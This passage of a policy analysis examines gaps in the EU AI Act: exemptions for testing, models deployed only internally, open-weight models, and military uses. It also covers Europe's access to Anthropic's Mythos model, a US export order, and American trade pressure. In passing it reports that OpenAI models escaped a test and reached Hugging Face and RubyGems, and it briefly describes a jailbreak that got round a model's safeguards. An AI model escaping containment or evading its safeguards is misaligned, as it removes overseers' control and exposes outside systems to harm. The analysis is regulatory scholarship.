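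The Commission has a stronger argument. It told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, points to similar wording in the code of practice, which requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

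Developers usually make many versions of a model from one pre-training run. On the Commission's view, these versions are probably all part of a single model's lifecycle. If so, once a developer has sold one version in Europe, the Act would also cover the developer's tests of unreleased versions.

The argument is weaker for a model from a new training run that nobody outside the company has used. If the company later releases the model, the duties would turn out to have covered the earlier test. But the Act might never apply to a model that the company scraps after an accident, and a worse accident makes scrapping more likely.

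This uncertainty affects what officials find out. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future ones. OpenAI reported that incident but not an earlier one in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Act required a report in that case too, and that the Commission has admitted it never received one.

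Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the law would need updating if the exemption covered escaped models. The Commission replied that internal use, including this kind of testing, "might constitute market placement" and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky said this did not give companies legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks the current text is enough, because nobody can read it as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that operates in the real world.

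The EU could probably close the gap for new versions of models already on sale by interpreting existing law to cover them. The Commission could publish its interpretation within months, but its existing guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*), and the EU's Court of Justice would have final authority over what the law means.

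For models from a new training run, it would be safer to amend the Act so that the exemption ends as soon as a model affects systems outside the test. The EU changed the Act on 8 July 2026, when it adopted the Digital Omnibus, but left both research exemptions in place. The problem became public later that month, when OpenAI disclosed the attack.

Even with a clear rule, regulators would still need a suitable remedy, because banning a model from the market has little effect if it isn't being offered there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also claim to have shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify what else they could demand, such as keeping a model off the internet until the company has solved the safety problem.

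### Models released only to chosen partners

According to the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, placing a model on the market includes supplying it free of charge in the course of business. The model does not have to be open to the public either. According to another law firm, Freshfields, the examples in the Commission's guidelines include offering a model through a chatbot, a public repository, a cloud service or an API (a connection through which other software uses the model), and copying it onto a customer's own servers. A developer that gives three selected European banks access to its strongest model has therefore placed that model on the market.

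The table applies the definition to five cases. The last three answers are uncertain.

| Who can use the model | Has the developer placed it on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| anyone in the EU, through a chatbot | yes |
| a few chosen companies in the EU, free of charge | yes, if this is part of the developer's business |
| chosen companies in the United States only | probably not |
| the developer's own staff in the EU | probably, if they use it as part of a working system |
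| the developer's own staff in the United States only | probably not |

American partners with European offices make the third case harder. *Why we have six months to regulate* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Amazon and Apple were among the first companies to receive Anthropic's Mythos. Whether such a release falls under the Act may depend on where the partners' employees use the model. Guidance could settle this, for example by treating a model as available in the EU once a partner's European staff can use it.

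### Models used only inside the company

Internal deployment is harder to fit into the Act. Article 2 covers AI systems that a company puts into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. But it covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market, so on a literal reading the Act does not cover a model that stays in-house.

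Pistillo sets out the case for the opposite conclusion in three steps:

1. Companies rarely use a bare model. They build it into a system with access to code, computing power and other tools, because it can do little useful work without them.
2. When a company gives this system to its staff in the EU, it puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service.

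Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. Recital 97 also contains an exception for models that a company uses for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that searches the company's own contracts might qualify, but a developer would struggle to argue the same for a model that writes much of the code for its next product.

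The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but does not specify which obligations are relevant. The Commission's guidelines also list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. Together, these passages make it more likely than not that the Act covers a frontier model that European staff use for product work.

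A developer might claim instead that it uses the model only for scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow because the Act separates scientific research from product research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows definitions from EU chemicals law. There, scientific research means work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a production process.

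By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be science, and using a model to speed up training the next flagship model would be product development. Pistillo accepts that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale. A discovery about how models learn can also end up in a product a year later.

The code of practice covers internal deployment more directly than the Act. Its definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself, so its ban on continuing when risks are unacceptable also applies in-house. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. In its report to the AI Office, the company must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due around the time of release, so the office may never receive one for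 a model that stays in-house.

Companies have kept important models in-house for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. The evaluator METR, which Pistillo cites, estimated that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. During that time, developers can use the current model to help build the next one. Some researchers fear that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. The AI Office might be reading about a newly released model while the company is already using its successor.

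New guidance could settle how the Act applies to in-house models used by staff in the EU, because the Commission would only have to state explicitly what its guidelines already suggest. Guidance could do much less about a model that a company reserves for its staff in San Francisco or London. Pistillo notes that the Act also covers AI systems abroad if someone uses their output in the EU, so sending a system's research results to an EU office might be enough to bring the system under the Act, but a company could avoid this by not sharing the results.

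A new law could attach the duty to the developer rather than to each model. California's SB 53 already does this by requiring large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The EU could make a similar duty a condition of selling any frontier model in Europe. A developer that hid a dangerous internal model would then risk its European revenue, although officials would still have to discover the model.

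### Open-weight models

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so on paper the maker of a leading Chinese open-weight model has the same duties as OpenAI.

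CEPS argues that these rules work only if European authorities can reach the developer. They also depend on the developer keeping control of the model after release. OpenAI runs its closed models on servers it controls, so it can cut off European users if the Commission orders a recall. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own copy but cannot delete copies that others have downloaded.

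CEPS's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations. Italy banned the company's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model's weights from Hugging Face and elsewhere.

The Italian case is weaker evidence than it seems, because Italy's data protection authority acted over the personal data the app collected. A person who runs the downloaded model on their own computer sends DeepSeek no data, so the authority had little reason to pursue the weights. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also did not yet apply. The case does show that banning an app doesn't stop people from downloading the model behind it, so a safety regulator worried about cyberattacks would need to address the model itself.

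In June 2026 CEPS estimated that open-weight models take about six months to match a new capability in closed models. Defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. The gap may be narrowing, since Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed closed models by only about three months in December. That comparison used general benchmarks, not tests of hacking skill.

### Duties for hosting platforms

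CEPS proposes putting duties on platforms where people download models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These platforms are easier to find and fine than a developer with no European office, and many businesses rely on them as a convenient source of models. Removing a dangerous model from a platform could reduce casual misuse, though it would not stop a determined criminal.

CEPS does not specify the duties. A platform would struggle to test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. It could more easily check whether the developer of a very large model had appointed an EU representative, and remove a model when the Commission ordered it to.

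The main difficulty, which CEPS itself describes, is that files spread through mirror sites, file-sharing networks and repositories in many countries. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex he doubted that a European restriction would matter if a model stayed available online. (He also said that the AI Office cannot restrict models at all, but Article 93 gives the Commission that power.) If Hugging Face removed a Chinese model, the developer could offer the same file from a site in China.

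The new duties might also burden researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish models alongside their papers on GitHub or Hugging Face may already fall under the Act, and that they lack the time, money and expertise to comply. A cautious platform might refuse their uploads. Limiting the new duties to models with systemic risk would avoid most of this problem, since very few academic groups can afford to train one.

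CEPS thinks existing law mostly covers open-weight models and that Europe mainly lacks the means to enforce it. This is right about developers' duties, but a new law would be needed to make platforms check models in advance. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company is generally not liable for what its users upload until it learns that the material is illegal, and Article 2 of the AI Act leaves that protection in place. The Commission could arguably use the existing rule by notifying a platform that a particular model breaks the AI Act. No law or guidance would let the Commission recall copies people have already downloaded, so European authorities have to act before release or help potential victims prepare.

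### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The exclusion mentions systems but not models, so a developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army must still meet the usual obligations for that model. The Act does not cover the army's own system. The text is less clear about a model built only for a defence ministry.

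The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a system that police also use against ordinary crime does not qualify. But an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. It also suggests that a court ruling could bring the Act's scope into line with earlier case law, which would narrow the exclusion.

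An ordinary EU law could not remove the exclusion entirely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases it partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, so only a treaty change could give the EU full authority. Even then, EU law would not cover a model that an American company built solely for the Pentagon.

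## Who decides whether Europe can examine and use the strongest models

Between April and September 2026, EU officials tried to get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. For 18 days in June, the US government barred all foreigners from the newest version. European law played little visible part in the dispute, which challenges the view that Europe can influence frontier AI through its rules alone.

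### Two months of requests

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April but did not release it to the public. It gave a preview version to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Most were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. By early June, the participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). European banks without access could not search their systems in the same way, and they had limited time to catch up. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

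The UK AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos before the rollout. As of 1 June, it was still the only government body outside the United States known to have had access (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). Neither the AI Office nor ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access.

By mid-May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. The company told officials a good deal about the model's risks but did not let them use it. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission its own cyber model through George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's work with governments, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Schaefer adds that the offer extended to European governments and businesses and included briefings by OpenAI's engineers.

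Anthropic may not have been free to give the EU access to Mythos. The White House had rejected its plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations, and EU access would probably need American approval, according to a Bloomberg report carried in the Miami Herald as *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Anthropic reportedly told EU officials to ask Washington for permission. MEXC, summarising a CNBC report, says American officials were worried about sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general, not the EU in particular.

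Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May, and within days Anthropic offered ENISA access. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much of the EU's systems Anthropic would see while ENISA used the model. The EU also had to set up its own security safeguards, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* notes, so Anthropic and Washington did not cause all of the delay.

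On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. The countries reportedly included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. If organisations there received the model, Anthropic had probably placed it on the EU market and the AI Act's duties applied to it, but the Commission could not enforce them for another two months.

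### The American order of 12 June

In early June Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 to approved partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, for sale to the public. On Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter placing both under export controls. Foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, could not use either model without a licence. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

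An American official told Axios that the administration acted because it feared for national security after another company said it had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a second motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that claim rests on one unnamed person.

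Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read particular code and fix the flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that new releases would more or less stop if every developer had to meet this standard. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP.

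Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. The AI Act is closer to this than Lutnick's letter was. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, later told Congress that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk.

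The order took effect much faster than any action the AI Office can take. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and had disabled both models worldwide by the end of the night. Even interim measures by the Commission would have required an initial finding against the company, and they would have applied only in the EU.

### Europe's protest and the lifting of the order

The Commission accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but objected to a ban based on nationality. Its spokesman, Regnier, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Virkkunen said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, von der Leyen told leaders and technology executives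 that both Europe and the United States gained if Europeans could safely use the best models, because the two used each other's technology and had connected financial systems (Hürriyet Daily News).

Britain asked for an exemption from the ban, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The ban also covered the British testers who had spent weeks before the launch helping Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. Britain's good relations with Anthropic had given it earlier access than the EU, but did not protect that access from the US government.

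EU officials raised the ban in Washington in the week of 22 June. Virkkunen said she had also raised it with the Trump administration herself, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. On 26 June the administration let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

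Under Lutnick's conditions, listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. None of the conditions concerned Europe, and no published account credits European lobbying with getting the restrictions lifted. During the dispute, American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone than to exempt one ally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

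Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. The company said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for other Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

### When ENISA got the model

Press accounts conflict on whether ENISA was already using Mythos when the order came. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, says Anthropic had given the agency access at the start of June. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access, but also describes Anthropic and the EU as still in talks. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 7 July that ENISA had gained restricted access.

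In June, ENISA almost certainly had an offer of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos but could not yet use the model. On 1 June an ENISA spokesperson said the two sides were still agreeing on the conditions, and an ENISA source told Agence Europe much the same (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). On 1 July the Commission stated that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). The Commission was well placed to know and had little reason to hide a success. Some of the confusion about whether ENISA had access probably began with early reports that Anthropic was "set to" give the agency access.

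On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not yet use (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). Apparently no one has publicly announced since then that ENISA has moved beyond Mythos 5. Anthropic's current version is 5.2, so the agency may be two versions behind.

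### Using a model and inspecting it

"Access to Mythos" can mean use by ordinary customers, use by agencies and companies to protect their own systems, or inspection by a regulator. Politicians and journalists often didn't distinguish between these, but the AI Act treats them very differently.

| Kind of access | Who wants it | What they do with the model | Can the AI Act compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
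| Customer use | businesses and the public | ordinary work | no |
| Defensive use | ENISA, banks, power companies | search their own software for flaws | no |
| Inspection | the AI Office and experts it appoints | test for systemic risk and check compliance | yes, since 2 August 2026, if the Act covers the model |

The Act sets conditions for offering a model in Europe but does not require anyone to offer one. Meta could therefore withhold its multimodal Llama models from European developers, and the Commission could only protest when Fable 5 became unavailable.

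Defensive use also depends on a contract, and the developer can set terms, limit the number of users and end the arrangement. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 seems to be mainly for defensive use, because it came out of the Glasswing talks, though Regnier had also said in June that access would help officials understand the model's risks. In its July action plan on AI and cybersecurity, the Commission promised a European "blueprint" for such access. According to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the blueprint will be guidance to help European organisations obtain access. It will not give them a right to access.

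The same plan deals separately with evaluation under the AI Act. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. Officials could use this power to find out how well Mythos plans cyberattacks, but not to give Mythos to a German bank or to scan the Spanish power grid for flaws.

Regnier blurred this difference in May, when he said that the powers starting in August would ensure that the Commission received access to Mythos "if needed". This fairly described what the AI Office could demand for itself, but Europe's finance ministers were asking for a tool their banks could use, and the August powers did not provide for that.

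Apart from the dispute over models not yet on the EU market, an American order could also block EU inspections. The June letter covered every foreign national and made no published exception for regulators, so EU inspectors would have needed an American licence to use Mythos 5. If the Commission had already had its powers and demanded access, Anthropic would have faced an EU fine for refusing or American penalties for agreeing. Anthropic might have challenged the American order in court. The Next Web reported that export lawyers doubted the Commerce Department could treat remote use of a model as an export.

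The power to compel inspection may also make companies less willing to give access voluntarily. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to work with the UK AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory powers. A company that shows a weakness to British testers gets advice, whereas the AI Office could use the same weakness as evidence against it. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, gave Schaefer a simpler explanation: the British institute had a proven record and the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The problem should shrink as the AI Office gains experience if Law is right, but not if Bertuzzi's explanation matters more.

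### How far Europe depends on permission

The events of June support the view that Europe can use the strongest models only as long as Washington allows it. The US government held back Anthropic's expansion plans in the spring, cut off foreign users in June and decided which organisations got Mythos 5 back first. It agreed the conditions with Anthropic alone. Some members of the European Parliament called this power a "kill switch". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

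The practical damage was modest, however. Fable 5 had been on sale for ten days at most, so few European organisations can have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. An order covering every model a hospital or ministry had used for years would be far more disruptive. To have the order lifted, Anthropic promised Washington closer cooperation, including government testing of its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Under the EU's code of practice, the AI Office gets only a report, not access to the model before launch.

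The ban also hurt the United States. Because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, American customers lost the models too, and the American security industry campaigned against the order. That gave Washington a strong reason to lift it quickly. Europeans may not keep this protection. If developers learn to verify their users' location and citizenship, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and there would be less pressure within the United States to end it.

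In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before a release, and he gave no sign that the government regretted what it had done. Chatham House argues that such unpredictability makes international cooperation on safety harder, and that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone needs in a crisis. Unpredictability is arguably worse for European officials than a strict but stable rule, since nobody can plan around an order that arrives on a Friday afternoon and may end in three weeks.

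### Whether the AI Act brought access

Supporters of regulation can argue from the timing that Anthropic gave way because the Commission had gained legal powers. In May, Anthropic was refusing requests for access, and the Commission was warning that its powers would take effect in August. They took effect on 2 August, and 39 days later ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

The order of events does not fit very well. Anthropic made its offer around 1 June, two months before the Commission could compel anything. The American order then interrupted the talks, and after 30 June Anthropic still had to coordinate foreign access with Washington. The remaining delay could simply be the time it took to do that and agree on terms. Nieuws.nl reports months of intense negotiation over how far ENISA could use the model.

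If Anthropic had been yielding to the new inspection power, the regulator would probably have received its newest model. Instead, ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, received the previous one. The Commission holds the inspection power through its AI Office, and there is no public sign that the office has used it on Mythos 5. Regnier himself credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention the Act.

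More plausibly, the prospect of supervision encouraged both companies to cooperate. They knew in May that the AI Office would soon supervise them, and both made offers to EU bodies in the weeks that followed. They had reason to help a future regulator rather than start the relationship with a dispute. But each company also had other motives. OpenAI could embarrass a rival by being generous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in April that he wanted allied governments to have Mythos, and European companies run software that American ones depend on. Britain had no power to demand access, yet obtained it before anyone in the EU.

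The legal power may have helped, but the timing does not show that it did. A formal demand for the current version of Mythos would be stronger evidence, particularly if Washington opposed it, but the Commission had not made one by early December.

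## Trade pressure from Washington and Europe's means of answering it

The June export order showed that Washington can cut off Europe's access to a model. Washington can also make European rules costly to enforce by retaliating against unrelated industries. Suppose the Commission fines an American developer and the United States responds with a tariff on European steel. The developer still owes the fine, but steelmakers now have a reason to ask their governments to prevent the next one. The Commission must then weigh the safety gained from a case against the losses in other industries. Developers can foresee this, so even a threat that Washington never carries out may make them less afraid of a fine.

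### The American tools

Washington's main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against foreign measures that the United States judges unfair to its businesses. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), headed by Jamieson Greer, can open a case on its own initiative or after a private petition. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes the procedure. A committee from several government departments reviews the complaint, holds hearings and recommends a response. USTR then asks for public comments on a list of proposed penalties before deciding.

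USTR can impose penalties over a foreign measure that breaks no trade agreement if it finds the measure "unreasonable" and a burden on American commerce. ITIF notes that the test of harm may be looser than in other US trade laws. The market research company TrendForce points out in *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) that the penalties can also fall on unrelated goods.

Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorise President Trump's global tariffs. The administration then turned to other legal tools, including several Section 301 investigations, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

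Washington can also charge fees to European service companies or restrict their business in the United States. It can act against individuals too, as when the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans over the EU's platform laws. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner whom the law firm Steptoe calls the architect of those laws. Visa bans don't hurt European exports, but they may worry officials who want to visit or work in the United States.

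Washington can also try to stop European rules from spreading. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* describes trade agreements in which Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala, Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia promised not to discriminate against American digital services. None of the agreements had entered into force when CSIS wrote. The negotiators had platform rules in mind, but the wording is broad enough that Washington could probably use it against an AI law that applied mostly to American developers. Larger countries have been harder to persuade. Brazil, for example, kept its digital markets bill despite a Section 301 investigation. The clauses therefore mainly threaten Europe's influence on the laws of smaller countries.

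### What Washington has objected to

Most American complaints concern two laws on online platforms. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and business users, and the Digital Services Act deals with illegal content. The table separates these complaints from those about AI.

| Date | American action | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | letter to the Commission and several governments | code of practice for general-purpose AI |
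| August 2025 | threat of tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules | digital rules in general |
| December 2025 | threat of fees or restrictions on European service companies | taxes, fines, lawsuits and directives affecting American service companies |
| Winter of 2025–26 | visa restrictions on five Europeans | platform laws |
| April 2026 | public criticism by a senior State Department official | AI Act and Digital Markets Act |
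| June 2026 | threat of 100 per cent tariffs | new national taxes on digital services |
| July 2026 | announcement of a Section 301 investigation | fines on American technology companies |

The US mission to the EU made the clearest American demand about general-purpose models in a letter of April 2025, writing that the Commission should not adopt the code of practice in its current form (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*). The mission called the code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

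The letter did not achieve its stated aim. The code came out more than two months late, but Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* also mentions intense lobbying by technology companies, so the American government was at most one cause of the delay. An AI Office official said in May that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the code under the new administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). Most of the leading American developers then signed the code despite their government's opposition.

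Later criticism of the AI Act was less specific. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, complained of the Act's "stifling effect" on AI development in Europe. Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation* reports that a Commission spokesperson replied that EU legislation was "non-negotiable", while the two sides discussed setting up a dialogue on digital policy. Helberg argued that the Act hurts Europe's own growth, which is a weaker basis for retaliation than harm to American companies.

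ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, told USTR that several EU laws, including the AI Act, each impose or will probably impose direct costs of more than $100 million a year on major American technology companies. ITIF argues against the Digital Markets Act on the grounds that five of the seven companies it covers are American. Critics could make a similar argument about the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, although these also apply to Mistral and to Chinese developers that sell in Europe.

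### From the December threat to the Google fine

On 16 December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accused the EU and some member states of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service companies. It said that if this continued, the United States would have to use "every tool at its disposal", which might include fees or restrictions on foreign services. It named European companies that had long enjoyed access to the American market, including the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and the AI company Mistral (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

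The statement did not single out the AI Act, but CEPA notes that people in Washington often discuss European technology rules, including the AI Act, as one package. The choice of Mistral also shows how a dispute about app stores could harm European AI. A fee on Mistral's American sales would hurt the EU's leading model developer, regardless of what the Commission did about frontier safety.

The next major confrontation came in July 2026. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July that members of Congress wanted a Section 301 case against both platform laws. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services. Greer responded that a real dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire", but his statement did not mention the AI Act (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement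 on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). On 24 July Trump announced an immediate investigation into European fines on Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and others (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

A Section 301 case can't start until USTR publishes a notice defining its scope, so an announcement by the president isn't enough. As of 27 July, TrendForce had found only political statements. The EU had kept enforcing its platform law. The Commission offered talks but said it would preserve its regulatory "autonomy", and it chose not to retaliate against new American tariffs over forced labour because they stayed within the 15 per cent cap in the July 2025 trade deal (Corlin and Ruffino (2026), *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*).

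In late November 2026 the United States proposed more tariffs on 14 trading partners over industrial overcapacity. Elvis Nilsson's *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* (2026) reports that the rate for affected European industries would rise from 15 to 20 per cent, which would breach the EU's trade deal with Washington. In March the Commission had promised to respond "firmly and proportionally" to such a breach, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Rejects US Trade Probe Allegations of Market Overcapacity* (2026). For now the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has a renewed mandate to negotiate (STVR's *EU Trade Commissioner to Resume US Tariff Negotiations*).

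### When a threat to enforce is believable

The Commission's choice can be written as a simple inequality. It gains from enforcing a rule only if

gain from enforcement > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

The gain from enforcement includes the harm avoided in the case itself and the better behaviour of other developers who see that the Commission is serious. The risk of retaliation includes only the added risk that enforcement creates, so a tariff the United States would impose anyway is no reason to hold back.

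Suppose, purely for illustration, that restricting an unsafe model is worth €3 billion to the EU and that American retaliation would cost it €8 billion. If the chance of retaliation is 30 per cent, the expected cost is €2.4 billion and the Commission should act, but at 50 per cent the expected cost is €4 billion and it should not. The expected cost equals the benefit at 37.5 per cent, so to deter the Commission, Washington only has to convince it that the chance of retaliation is higher than that.

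A developer can make the same calculation. With a one in five chance of the maximum fine, the hypothetical developer described earlier faced an expected penalty of $240 million, about what it would lose from almost five months of delay in Europe. If trade threats reduce the chance of a fine to one in twenty, the expected penalty falls to $60 million, equal to the loss from about five weeks of delay in Europe or less than a week worldwide. The developer then has much less reason to spend extra time on testing, even though Washington has done nothing for it directly.

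Trade pressure may deter enforcement of safety rules more easily than enforcement of competition rules. When Google favours its own services, rivals and customers can point to what they lose, but the benefit of restricting a dangerous model is avoiding an accident. Officials will find it hard to put a convincing value on an accident that did not happen, while a carmaker can tell them exactly what a tariff would cost. The pressure probably also pushes the Commission towards milder measures. A request for information is less likely to provoke a tariff than a recall, and officials still learn something from it.

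Washington weakens its threat of tariffs over EU technology rules by also imposing tariffs for many other reasons. In 2026 it cited forced labour and overcapacity, and in August it also pressed the EU to ease its supply-chain laws, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). If Europeans conclude that restraint in regulating technology does not protect them from tariffs, they have less reason to hold back. CEPA also reports that officials in Brussels privately think open attacks on EU rules are more likely to hinder than help efforts to loosen them, because nobody wants to be seen giving in.

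### Twenty-seven governments with different exposure

The inequality treats the EU as one actor. The next table divides the same illustrative gain and expected cost among the member states, assuming a 30 per cent chance of retaliation.

| | Gain | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large exporter of cars to the United States | €0.6 billion | €1.4 billion | −€0.8 billion |
| A state that hosts many American technology companies | €0.2 billion | €0.5 billion | −€0.3 billion |
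| The other 25 states together | €2.2 billion | €0.5 billion | +€1.7 billion |
| EU total | €3.0 billion | €2.4 billion | +€0.6 billion |

The EU as a whole gains from enforcement, but two governments lose and will probably argue against it. The other governments could in theory compensate them, but most of the gain is avoided harm, which they cannot transfer to a carmaker. Washington can also choose which goods to target so that the losses fall on the governments it most wants to influence.

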